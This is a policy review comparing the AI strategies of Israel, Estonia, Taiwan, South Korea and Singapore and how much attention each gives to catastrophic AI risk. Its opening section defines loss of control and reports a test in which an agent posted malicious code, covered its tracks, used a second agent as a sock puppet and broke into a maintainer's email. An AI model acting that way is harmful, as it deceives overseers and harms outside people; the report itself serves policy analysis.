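# How Israel, Estonia, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore approach long-term AI risk

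## The five states and the question

Israel, Estonia, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore are technologically advanced states with serious worries about their security. All five governments have adopted strategies for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to promote economic growth, improve public services and strengthen their armed forces. They differ considerably in how much attention they give to the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The question here is why they differ. Military danger and the strength of the local technology industry are the obvious candidate explanations, but either could lead a government to pay more attention to these risks or less.

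### What long-term AI risk means

Long-term AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophe through loss of human control, mass-casualty misuse or destabilised conflict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the fullest shared account of the first two. This review of the science grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it.

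Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Three conditions would have to coincide. First, the systems would need the ability to evade monitoring, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut them down. Second, they would have to tend to use that ability against people's wishes, either because someone directed them to or because training had left them with the wrong goal. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Third, people would have to deploy such systems where they could do damage, for instance with access to power grids, financial systems or cloud computing.

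Mass-casualty misuse requires only a person with bad intentions and a capable model, so it could happen even if AI systems stay under human control. The main worry is biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

Destabilised conflict is harder to define, and the international report has no chapter on military AI. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. If it hits a bus instead of a tank, that is a grave failure but an ordinary risk of military AI. The risk becomes long-term when AI in weapons or command systems could start or widen a major war that no leader chose. This distinction matters when reading government papers, because a defence ministry can have a careful policy on autonomous weapons and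 no view on loss of control.

Present harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and breaches of privacy, are another separate category, and most AI laws began by addressing them. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of their 2026 edition, having covered them the year before, but kept scams, job losses and dependence on AI companions. "AI safety" in an official document may therefore refer to almost anything on this list.

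Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause loss of control and that the warning signs came from laboratory settings, but their evidence stops at December 2025 and some of it is out of date. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a later case from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks). An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. It then covered its tracks, set up a second agent to pose as a user of the product and make the malicious request look reasonable, and broke into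 the email of the person who maintained the software. This falls far short of a permanent loss of control, but it does show deception and evasion of oversight aimed at someone outside the laboratory.

Paul Christiano, who told that story in public, thinks an AI takeover could come much sooner than "long-term" suggests. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, Field reports, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control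 what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano is towards the alarmed end of a wide range of expert opinion, but three years is short by the standards of defence planning. That period would end in late 2029, at about the same time as Estonia's current four-year spending plan. Taiwan's government has a military spending goal for 2030, and NATO's members have until 2035 to reach theirs. The current US military aid arrangement with Israel covers 2019 to 2028. An official who sets AI catastrophe aside as too distant for the current plan is therefore taking a side in the experts' dispute, perhaps without noticing. "Long-term" is best read as describing a kind of harm, without implying when it might occur.

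### Why these five, and where the label strains

The five states are usually described as something like "small, advanced and insecure". Each has far more populous countries nearby, relies heavily on technology for its income and defence, and needs foreign chips, models or protection. American and Chinese companies dominate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and none of the five states can determine how it develops.

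The table gives the latest comparable figures, with populations rounded. Defence spending figures come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, except for Estonia's, which are NATO figures reported in *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, a think tank in Tallinn. The shares for research and development (R&D) come from OECD (2026) for Israel and South Korea, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's R&D spending tops NT$1 trillion in 2024* (2025) for Taiwan, and Eurostat data in Via Baltica for Estonia. Singapore's share is calculated from the totals in the National Research Foundation's *National RIE Survey of Singapore 2023*.

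| State | Population | Defence, % of GDP | R&D, % of GDP | Main threat | Main technology strength | Chief security partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 10 million | 7.8 (2025) | 6.8 (2024) | Iran and allied armed groups | Software and cybersecurity | United States |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | At least 3.5 (2025); 5.1 (2026 estimate) | 2.0 (2024) | Russia | Digital government and software start-ups | NATO, above all the United States |
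| Taiwan | 23 million | 2.1 (2025) | 4.1 (2024) | China | Advanced chip manufacturing | United States, without a defence treaty |
| South Korea | 52 million | 2.6 (2025) | 5.1 (2024) | North Korea | Memory chips and home-grown AI models | United States, by treaty |
| Singapore | 6 million | 3.0 (2025) | 2.0 (2023) | No declared enemy | Chip manufacturing | United States, without a defence treaty |

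Some of these figures are less certain than they appear. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Estonia's defence capabilities will be strengthened this year* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at 5.43% of GDP, while NATO puts it at 5.11%. For 2025, ERR News' *Estonia spends €769 per person on national defense in 2025* gives 3.42%, slightly below NATO's revised figure. SIPRI and NATO also count spending differently, so Estonia's row is not exactly comparable with the others. SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, so Israel's total excludes $3.8 billion from the United States. Including it would raise Israel's share by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

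The word "small" fits South Korea poorly. It has more people than Spain, and its military budget of $47.8 billion was the thirteenth largest in the world in 2025, just behind Israel's. It looks small only beside its neighbours. Japan spent $62.2 billion and China an estimated $336 billion, according to SIPRI.

Singapore is hard to call "insecure" in the sense that applies to the other four states. Israel has been fighting on several fronts since October 2023. Estonian ministers and generals explicitly name Russia as the threat, Chinese forces drill around Taiwan, and South Korea's arms programme is a response to North Korean missiles and nuclear weapons. Singapore's government points to no such enemy, yet it spends a larger share of GDP on defence than Taiwan does, so military spending is not a reliable measure of danger.

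The word "state" fits Taiwan and Estonia imperfectly, for different reasons. Taiwan governs itself, but most governments do not recognise it and it has no seat at the United Nations. Estonia is a recognised state with a UN seat, but much of its AI law is set at the European Union level.

### What might explain the differences

A sceptic would expect all five to do very little. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that small members of an alliance tend to pay less than their share because they benefit from protection that the large members buy anyway. Frontier AI safety has the same structure. If American companies build models that stay under control, Estonians benefit whether or not Estonia spent anything on the problem. This view explains why a small state would neglect the problem, but not why one would work on it.

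Military threats could make governments pay even less attention to long-term AI risk. Ministers who fear an invasion or a missile attack this year may have no time for a danger that experts disagree about. They may also see AI mainly as a means of survival, and safety rules as slowing it down. Mark Zachary Taylor argued in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) that governments support science and technology most when they fear outside enemies more than rivals at home. That would explain large AI budgets in Israel or Taiwan, but it is no reason to expect those budgets to include money for safety.

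The opposite is also plausible. A state with a hostile neighbour has officials whose job is to imagine disasters that have not happened yet, and they could carry that habit over to AI. If military threat crowds out distant risks, loss of control over AI should get the least attention in Israel, Estonia and Taiwan and the most in Singapore. If it makes officials more alert to those risks, the order should be roughly reversed.

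A strong technology industry can also give a state reasons both for and against acting on AI risk. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of new ways of fighting depends on their cost and how much armed forces must reorganise to use them. States with the money and flexibility adopt early. If we extend his argument to AI, a state with capable firms and engineers should meet the technology's problems sooner and have more to regulate at home. South Korea is the clearest case. Of the twelve language models that Bengio and colleagues list as examples of general-purpose AI, one is South Korean and none comes from the other four states. South Korea is also the only one of the five with its own national law that puts duties on developers of the most powerful models. In Estonia, such duties come from the European Union's AI Act.

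But industries lobby, and George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic argument that businesses bend regulation to their own benefit. High tech makes up about 17% of Israel's GDP and more than half of its exports, according to *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds innovation. Few finance ministers would burden a sector that large without good reason.

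What the industry makes probably matters as much as its size. Taiwan's strength is chip manufacturing, and its government is paying to maintain it. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026) describes a programme of new research facilities and local design tools. Chip manufacturing in Singapore came to S$160.2 billion in 2025, with about 34,000 workers, according to EDB, its economic development agency. Chipmakers have little reason to fight a safety law for AI models, which would apply to other companies, but they have good reason to care about who may buy their chips. Estonia and Singapore spend almost the same share of GDP on R&D, so if research effort determined policy, theirs should be similar.

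Threat and industry may both matter less than a state's position among other states, including its dependence on an ally. Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), described how allies fear abandonment and stay close to their protector to prevent it. A government that needs American weapons or chips may copy Washington's position on AI, cautious or not. The Israeli draft treats membership of Pax Silica, a US-led agreement among partner states on secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, as a strategic asset for this reason. But the United States is the main protector of all five states, so dependence on it cannot by itself explain why they differ, though the degree of dependence might.

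Diplomatic status has a more direct effect, because a government cannot join a body that will not admit it. Israel, South Korea and Singapore each nominated an adviser to the international safety report. Estonia was represented only by the European Union's nominee, and Taiwan was not represented.

A state may also want to be a convenor, the place where others meet. Robert Keohane suggested in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) that leaders of weaker states turn to international organisations because they cannot influence the international system alone. Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) showed how the Scandinavian countries gained influence by promoting standards of good conduct. Singapore has lent its name to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. A state can want to be a convenor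 even if it faces no immediate threat from an enemy and has no frontier AI developer. It can also want the role for prestige, in which case its commitment may be weak.

### Five questions for the documents

Comparing five governments across several languages and kinds of document invites cherry-picking, so each state gets the same questions.

1. Does the government name loss of control or catastrophic misuse? General words such as "trustworthy" or "responsible" are not enough. Nor is the word "risk", which in the Israeli draft's opening summary means that the country's high-tech industry could lose its lead.
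2. Who is responsible? The answer could be a ministry, a regulator or an AI safety institute. A named office with staff counts for more than a committee that meets twice a year.
3. What money goes with it? Totals for AI or for science tell us little here. South Korea's government will put 200 trillion won into AI, chips, biotechnology and other strategic fields over five years, as 송 (2026), in *'추격형 성장' 꼬리표 뗀다…대체불가 기술강국 승부수*, reports, and Singapore's has committed S$37 billion to research and innovation from 2026 to 2030. Neither headline figure tells us what share, if any, pays for work on catastrophic risk.
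4. Is any duty binding? This means a legal obligation with a consequence for ignoring it. It also matters whom the duty covers, and whether the armed forces are exempt.
5. What international safety work has the government promised? Signing a declaration is cheap. Hosting a research programme or sending staff to joint tests is less so.

The lack of a public position on long-term AI risk should be interpreted cautiously, especially in defence, where ministries keep much of their planning secret. Officials in Tel Aviv or Taipei may worry about runaway AI without saying so publicly. But an unpublished worry places no duty on companies and gives other governments nothing to act on.

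## Israel: AI plans built around keeping a lead

Of the five states, Israel spends the largest share of its income on both defence and research. Its governments have commissioned national AI plans since 2018. The stated aim, which has barely changed, is to put Israel among the world's leading AI countries or keep it there, and the planners' main worry is that its position will decline.

### Four plans and what they received

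Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the first plan in 2018. He gave the job to Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general, and Eviatar Matania, who had written a similar plan for cybersecurity. Hundreds of experts volunteered over about two years, and the final report proposed funding of NIS 10 billion (new Israeli shekels). It reached the ministries only in September 2020, after repeated elections. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the State Comptroller of Israel's audit of national preparedness, found that no authorised government forum had discussed the recommendations and that nobody had budgeted for them.

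By then a second plan was almost ready. The Telem Forum, a voluntary grouping of the public bodies that fund research infrastructure, had appointed a committee under Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist. In December 2020 the committee recommended about NIS 5 billion. The government approved about NIS 1 billion in two phases, and the agencies were slow to commit the money. By the end of 2023 they had signed contracts worth NIS 220 million out of roughly NIS 550 million for the first phase. For supercomputing, they had signed contracts worth NIS 30 million out of NIS 270 million. The Defense Ministry's research directorate signed its NIS 37 million contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. The cabinet approved the second phase in February 2023, but the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) did not announce its launch until September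 2024.

Netanyahu then gave the task to Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general whom he had also asked for a defence budget plan. In August 2025, Nagel's committee proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years. About NIS 18 billion would go to a state-owned supercomputer with 60,000 of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Another NIS 2 billion would pay for developing researchers and bringing others home from abroad, and NIS 1 billion for training in high schools and the army.

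The fourth plan comes from the National AI Directorate, which Netanyahu set up in his own office. Its head is Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who commanded the army's visual intelligence unit. The cabinet approved the programme in June 2026, and Askal presented the details in August, during an election campaign. Globes, in *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, was unimpressed. The plan included 30 hours of AI lessons a year for two school grades, a quantum computer tender with no stated budget, and a drive to bring home 100 scientists, three of whom had agreed so far.

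| Plan | Sum recommended | Sum granted |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Matania, published 2020 | NIS 10 billion | Nothing |
| Berry committee, 2020 | NIS 5 billion | About NIS 1 billion in two phases |
| Nagel committee, 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years | NIS 120 million to set up the Directorate; NIS 3 billion reported for 2026 |
| AI Directorate, 2026 | No itemised budget | The same money as in the row above |

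Every plan has included the supercomputer, each time at a higher price. Ben-Israel and Matania put it at about NIS 1 billion over five years, Berry at NIS 2.2 billion and Nagel at NIS 18 billion. So far, Israel has a machine with about 4,000 processors. The company Nebius runs it, and the public programme subsidises access to about a quarter of it.

The cabinet's new target is 100,000 processors. Globes calculated that this many of Nvidia's newest model would cost $13.5 billion, more than Nagel's entire budget. Officials in the Finance Ministry and the Directorate would reportedly settle for another 3,000 to 6,000 for government and universities, and encourage private companies to buy tens of thousands more. The target is therefore best read as a number the cabinet hopes the whole economy will reach.

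### Two budgets for one Directorate

Press reports of the Directorate's budget differ by a factor of 25. The Jerusalem Post reports NIS 120 million, mostly for 2026, and then NIS 13 million a year from 2027. Globes reports NIS 3 billion for 2026 alone. Both reports give the Directorate 20 staff positions.

The two figures probably cover different things. The Jerusalem Post describes its figure as money for establishing the office, and the later NIS 13 million as covering salaries and running costs. That comes to NIS 650,000 per post, which is plausible for a small government office but far too little for a computing programme. The larger figure seems to be programme money, mostly for processors. Globes reports that the Directorate expected NIS 2.5 billion for processors, plus NIS 1.1 billion that the government had already approved for higher education and then moved to the Directorate's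 budget, for a total of NIS 3.6 billion. The Finance Ministry then merged the sums and allowed an increase of only NIS 1 billion. Globes does not explain how this fits with a total of NIS 3 billion, so that figure is best treated as an upper estimate of what Askal can spend.

The election has put even that in doubt. Netanyahu made AI a campaign theme, and The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu promises high-tech entrepreneur Dobronsky AI minister role* reported that he had promised to make Oren Dobronsky, a candidate from his Likud party, AI minister. The vote produced no clear winner and left Netanyahu's bloc short of a majority, according to AP's *Netanyahu bloc falls short of majority as Israel enters coalition talks* (2026). On 6 December Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, told the president that he had formed a coalition. Lubell and Scheer (2026), in *Israel's Eisenkot announces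 new government, set to unseat Netanyahu*, expected a confidence vote within days.

Askal was still in his post in November, but a new government could easily close or shrink an office of 20 people that its predecessor's leader created and promoted. Political upheaval ended the Ben-Israel and Matania plan, and the comptroller found that a separate Innovation Ministry programme stalled after the change of government in January 2023.

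A change of aim looks much less likely. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, formed his own AI advisory committee before the election. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy*, it too was meant to make Israel a global and regional leader in AI.

### "An existential necessity"

The Nagel committee wrote that leadership in AI is "not a strategic option but an existential necessity". The committee used "existential" to describe what might happen to Israel without enough AI, whereas most writing on long-term AI risk uses it to describe what advanced AI might do to humanity.

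*Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, a critique by two researchers at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, sets out the reasoning behind the sentence. The United States and China are in an accelerating race, and whoever leads it will shape the world's political and economic order. Israel's security doctrine has long relied on being better equipped and more skilled than its enemies, who outnumber it, so on this reasoning Israel must lead in AI.

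The committee's premises do not justify its proposal that Israel be among the top five AI countries in the world. To keep its edge, Israel needs only to stay ahead of Iran and Hezbollah, and American models and chips might let it do that as well as Israeli ones would, so long as Israel could count on getting them. The argument also has implications for safety that the committee may not have intended. If national survival depends on a lead in AI, any rule that slows Israeli developers threatens survival, and a safety measure would be very hard to justify.

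The INSS critique by Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin, subtitled "Rushing Toward the AI Abyss", warns about waste rather than dangerous AI. It argues that the committee chased status symbols, such as places in international rankings and a giant state-owned computer, and that a government is badly suited to running such a machine. It recommends instead giving universities computing credits, building a modest centre for sensitive public data and encouraging American companies to build data centres with Israeli partners. INSS itself had earlier recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. The two sides disagree about how to get ahead, and neither discusses whether the technology could get out of control.

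In November 2026 Askal told a conference at Tel Aviv University that AI would soon run electricity, water and health care. Countries without a plan would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years, he warned, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports. i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever controls it will control the switch of states." He proposes sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres that the state itself controls, so that no foreign company or government can cut it off.

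Askal is worried about losing control of AI to foreign owners, and his concern covers the same power grids and hospitals that appear in safety researchers' scenarios. An Israeli model running the grid from an Israeli data centre would solve his problem, but it would leave open whether the model itself could be trusted. He did call for AI that people can trust, with clear responsibility for its results, and for defending AI systems against attack. These aims are sensible but general enough to fit almost any AI policy.

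### The draft strategy and the cabinet decision

The Israel Innovation Authority's draft strategy of April 2026 is unusually frank about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It describes AGI, and perhaps superintelligence after it, as systems "capable of reasoning, planning, and acting autonomously at or beyond human level". It presents the race towards such systems as one of two paths for AI. The other is "physical AI", which covers robots, drones, vehicles and sensors that perceive and act in the physical world.

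The Authority concludes that Israel does not have the computing power, capital or firms to reach AGI first, and never will. It expects any breakthrough to come from Silicon Valley or China, and says Israeli companies should turn it into products.

The Authority considers physical AI the better investment because it would be valuable "under any plausible technological scenario". If AGI arrives, the Authority argues, it will need a "body" of sensors and chips, and software that turns its understanding into "safe action". If AGI is delayed, physical applications will matter even more. The Authority does not consider a scenario in which AGI arrives and people cannot control it.

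So the answer to the first of the five questions is no. The draft does not name loss of control or catastrophic misuse, although its authors plainly take the arrival of AGI seriously. The words "safe" and "safety" appear about a dozen times, with several meanings:

- The AI researcher Yann LeCun's company promises systems that are "controllable and safe", in a quotation that the Authority uses to show that prominent researchers are betting on physical AI.
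- "Safety research" is one of three kinds of frontier work that multinational companies could do more of in Israel, beside core models and new architectures.
- Regulation should protect "public safety and trust" while helping companies to develop and export.
- Israeli experts should contribute to international standards, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, safety and defence-related AI.
- An appendix mentions Israel's participation in the network of national AI safety institutes.
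- A diagram of data-centre technology includes "fire suppression & safety systems".

The Authority mentions human control when it describes companies built around AI. It says people there will move from operating software to "supervising, guiding, and controlling AI systems", while the most advanced products will plan and act with minimal human intervention. It does not discuss how people will keep control as such products become normal.

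The draft's most concrete safety proposal is to create certification pathways for autonomous systems that work alongside people, including robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Israel would develop these pathways with foreign regulators and draw on the army's operational experience. The motive is commercial, since Israeli companies will struggle to sell such machines without recognised approval. One of the draft's targets is for an Israeli company to cross a major international regulatory threshold.

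Certification could still prevent accidents, especially as the Authority also wants to move autonomous technology from the defence establishment into civilian markets. It would give Israel inspectors and test methods it could later use for other purposes. But testing whether a delivery robot stops for a child shows little about whether a general-purpose model would evade its operators.

On responsibility, the draft refers to a government knowledge centre for AI regulation and ethics, a forum of regulators and a panel of outside experts. None has catastrophic risk as its stated task. The Authority specifies no funding amount for the certification pathways or for safety research.

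It also proposes no binding duty on developers of powerful models. It recommends keeping Israeli rules close to the American and British approach, and warns that rules significantly stricter than those in the United States would drive companies away. Its international promises are to take part in three to five working groups at the main standards bodies and to help write governance rules through the OECD and the United Nations.

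The cabinet decision of 16 June 2026 contains even less about AI risk. Israel National News lists eight key provisions: computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, international partnerships, training, the labour market, a national institute, "cyber AI" with physical AI, and public services. The closest they come to addressing a security risk from AI is a plan to counter deepfakes. There is no mention of AGI, dangerous capabilities or testing advanced models. The danger Askal describes in comments on the decision, also carried in JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*, is that some countries will have to rely on technology that others develop.

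The new National Institute for Impact Oriented AI will apply AI to nine national challenges, including health, ageing and education, according to i24NEWS. Early examples include fourth-grade mathematics and traffic on Highway 6, and the institute aims to bring five projects to the implementation stage within a year. i24NEWS reports no role for it in testing frontier models, though it could easily be mistaken for an AI safety institute in an international list.

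This does not necessarily mean that Israel is indifferent to long-term AI risk. Israeli governments have granted only a fraction of what their advisers wanted, even for the computers and researchers they describe as vital. A state that cannot spend its supercomputer budget might not have spent a safety budget either. But every committee did ask for a supercomputer, which suggests that safety was a lower priority.

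### Exceptions

The national programme has supported some relevant work. It paid for TRUST.AI, a consortium of companies and research groups that works on model robustness and reliability. This research can help with control, since a model that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations is hard to oversee. Israel also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first international treaty on the subject, though it excludes national defence.

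The State Comptroller criticised the government for never approving the regulatory principles that two ministries had published in December 2023. The auditors wanted people to remain central to decision-making, but the harms they listed were present ones, to dignity, privacy, equality and transparency. They measured "preparedness" mainly by budgets, skills and Israel's competitive position.

The clearer exceptions are outside government. Yuval Noah Harari and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, both of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Shalev-Shwartz is also chief technology officer of Mobileye, the driver-assistance company that the Innovation Authority cites as a leader in physical AI, so at least one senior figure in the industry that the strategy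 is meant to promote shares the concern. The article urged companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics, which would have meant more than NIS 300 million of Israel's NIS 1 billion programme. In civil society, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, a small research non-profit founded by David Manheim, works directly on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

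Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has an office in Tel Aviv and describes a safe superintelligence as its only product. The Innovation Authority cites the company, valued at $32 billion, as proof that a frontier company can operate in Israel and as a reason to try to attract OpenAI and Anthropic, but attaches no significance to the company's safety goal.

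Irregular, an Israeli-founded firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used its evaluations. AI safety institutes also test for this kind of catastrophic misuse. The work draws on cybersecurity, Israel's main technological strength, so the Israeli government could find people to staff a safety institute if it wanted one.

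### Military AI since October 2023

The Israeli AI systems with the most serious known consequences are military. The comptroller's audit briefly mentions that the army used AI widely in the war that began in October 2023, including to identify and locate hostages and the dead. Journalists have described in much more detail the army's use of AI in choosing targets.

Three systems recur in their accounts. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender rates individuals by how closely their data resemble those of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy? tracks people the army has already marked as targets and alerts operators when a target enters a particular place, often the family home.

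Such tools greatly increase the number of targets an army can find. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

The most detailed allegations come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. After a manual check of a sample suggested that it was right about 90% of the time, the army allowed it to be used widely. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the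 first weeks their commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant.

The army rejected this account. It told *The Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and check it against international law and the army's own rules.

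This disagreement is partly about wording, because a database that combines many sources can also produce a rating. The factual dispute is over how thoroughly anyone checked the results. Abraham's sources were anonymous but specific, and the army's description of its rules does not show what officers did under pressure. The army holds the records of review times and errors that would settle the matter.

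Later reporting suggests that the number of tools has grown. *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer, *The New York Times*, 2025) describes an audio tool that helped estimate the location of the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari from his phone calls. The strike that killed him in October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The article also describes an Arabic-language chatbot for analysts that sometimes gave wrong answers.

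People approve the targets and launch the strikes, so none of these tools is an autonomous weapon. The deaths are a grave present harm in a war that leaders chose to fight, and the connection to long-term risk is indirect. If Abraham's sources are right, the machine produced targets faster than people could examine them, so human approval remained a formal requirement but people gave it less time and attention. The same could happen wherever a state relies on human approval to control a fast AI system, including in decisions that could start or widen a war.

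Israel has responded by expanding its military AI institutions. In January 2025 the Defense Ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration within its research directorate to bring together the development of AI and autonomous systems for all branches of the military. The directorate's head, Daniel Gold, had argued in 2024 that more AI would improve operational decisions and preserve the army's qualitative edge. The national AI programme also pays to train about 100 research master's graduates a year as AI experts during their military service. Most details of the defence budget are secret, so total spending on military AI can't be compared with civilian spending.

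One outside limit on military AI did take effect in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Defense Ministry. *The Guardian* and its partners had reported that military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. The Innovation Authority's draft refers to the episode in a list of risks to Israel's computing supply, along with damage to undersea cables. The draft proposes a "limited sovereign core" of computing for defence and classified work that no supplier could switch off.

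## Estonia: a national defence AI strategy and safety rules from the European Union

Unlike Israel, Estonia has binding rules for developers of powerful AI models, because it belongs to the European Union (EU). The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces its rules for the most capable models. Estonian ministers had a vote on the Act, but Estonia cannot change it on its own. The Act leaves defence to national governments, and Estonia has written its own defence AI policy.

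### What Brussels regulates

The Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The Commission can add other models to the category. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that ignores these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

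These rules cover loss of control. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks to examine: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For Estonia, the answer is therefore yes to two of the five questions, on naming the danger and on binding duties, though because of EU rules rather than Estonian ones. No Estonian company is known to train a model near the threshold. The rules mostly bind American firms and place little burden on Estonia, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected.

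The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A product that also has civilian customers is still covered, and the developer of a commercial model keeps its duties under the Act even if an army becomes a customer. The Estonian forces plan to use commercial technology where they can, so some of their tools will come from companies that already test under EU rules.

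But the Act does not govern how an army uses such a model, including which sensors, weapons or command systems the army connects to it and how freely the model may act. In defence, the Estonian government therefore decides whether to deploy a capable system where it could do damage. Such deployment is one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control.

### The defence strategy of 2025

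The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025), the country's first, sets out the government's approach. The ministry compares AI's potential effect on humankind to that of the Industrial Revolution, whose main significance, in the ministry's view, was that it changed the balance of power between states.

The strategy has three objectives. The first is direct military advantage through faster decisions, intelligence analysis and targeting, especially in cyberspace and air defence, where attacks can outpace human reactions. The second is more efficient logistics and administration. The third is a stronger local defence industry with more to export. The ministry then sets out five lines of action:

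1. Create a unit in charge of the forces' digital and technological development, possibly under a chief innovation officer.
2. Build digital infrastructure that can run AI and exchange data between units and with allies.
3. Teach AI skills at the military academy and pay for more specialist degrees.
4. Work with companies, universities and civilian agencies, and change laws so that classified systems can use AI.
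5. Join allied networks, above all with the Nordic and Baltic states, Britain and the United States.

The ministry's goals for 2030 include early warning and fast decisions at every level of warfare, and systems that work with those of its allies. It also aims to build on civilian capabilities, cooperate with local industry and NATO, and keep reviewing projects. None of these goals has a numerical target, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether Estonia has reached an "adequate" level of interoperability.

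The ministry considers it "critical" that the AI Act exempts defence. It describes a dilemma in which Western governments want thorough regulation and ethical use, but Russia and China develop military AI under far fewer constraints, and Estonia cannot accept inferior weapons. Its argument is more modest than the Nagel committee's in Israel, because Estonia wants to keep up with its enemy and its allies and does not claim that it must lead.

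The argument is stronger against some rules than others. A certification process that delays a drone by a year helps Russia, but the army that will use a targeting system benefits from checks that it still works under jamming or that its operator can switch it off. The ministry does not distinguish between these two kinds of rule, though it accepts several of the second kind. It endorses NATO's six principles for military AI, including "governability", which covers the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also wants a person to have the final say over lethal force, including through presets or a kill switch.

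Under the strategy, the new unit is supposed to establish "AI risk thresholds", the phrase in the document that seems most relevant to catastrophic risk. In AI companies' safety policies, a threshold usually means a level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger safeguards. A defence ministry could just as easily mean the error rate it will accept in software that recognises tanks. That meaning seems more likely here, because the phrase appears only once, next to "indicators and budget requirements". The thresholds would belong in an implementation plan that the ministry keeps secret.

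The ministry never mentions loss of control over AI or catastrophic misuse. It comes closer to the third kind of long-term risk, destabilised conflict. It reports that Vladimir Putin favours weapons that engage almost automatically and that Russia hopes AI will make up for its technological weaknesses, and it concludes that Estonia must act faster too. If two opposing armies both shorten the time for human judgement, they could start a war by accident or widen one, but the ministry does not discuss this risk.

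### What the funding pledge is worth

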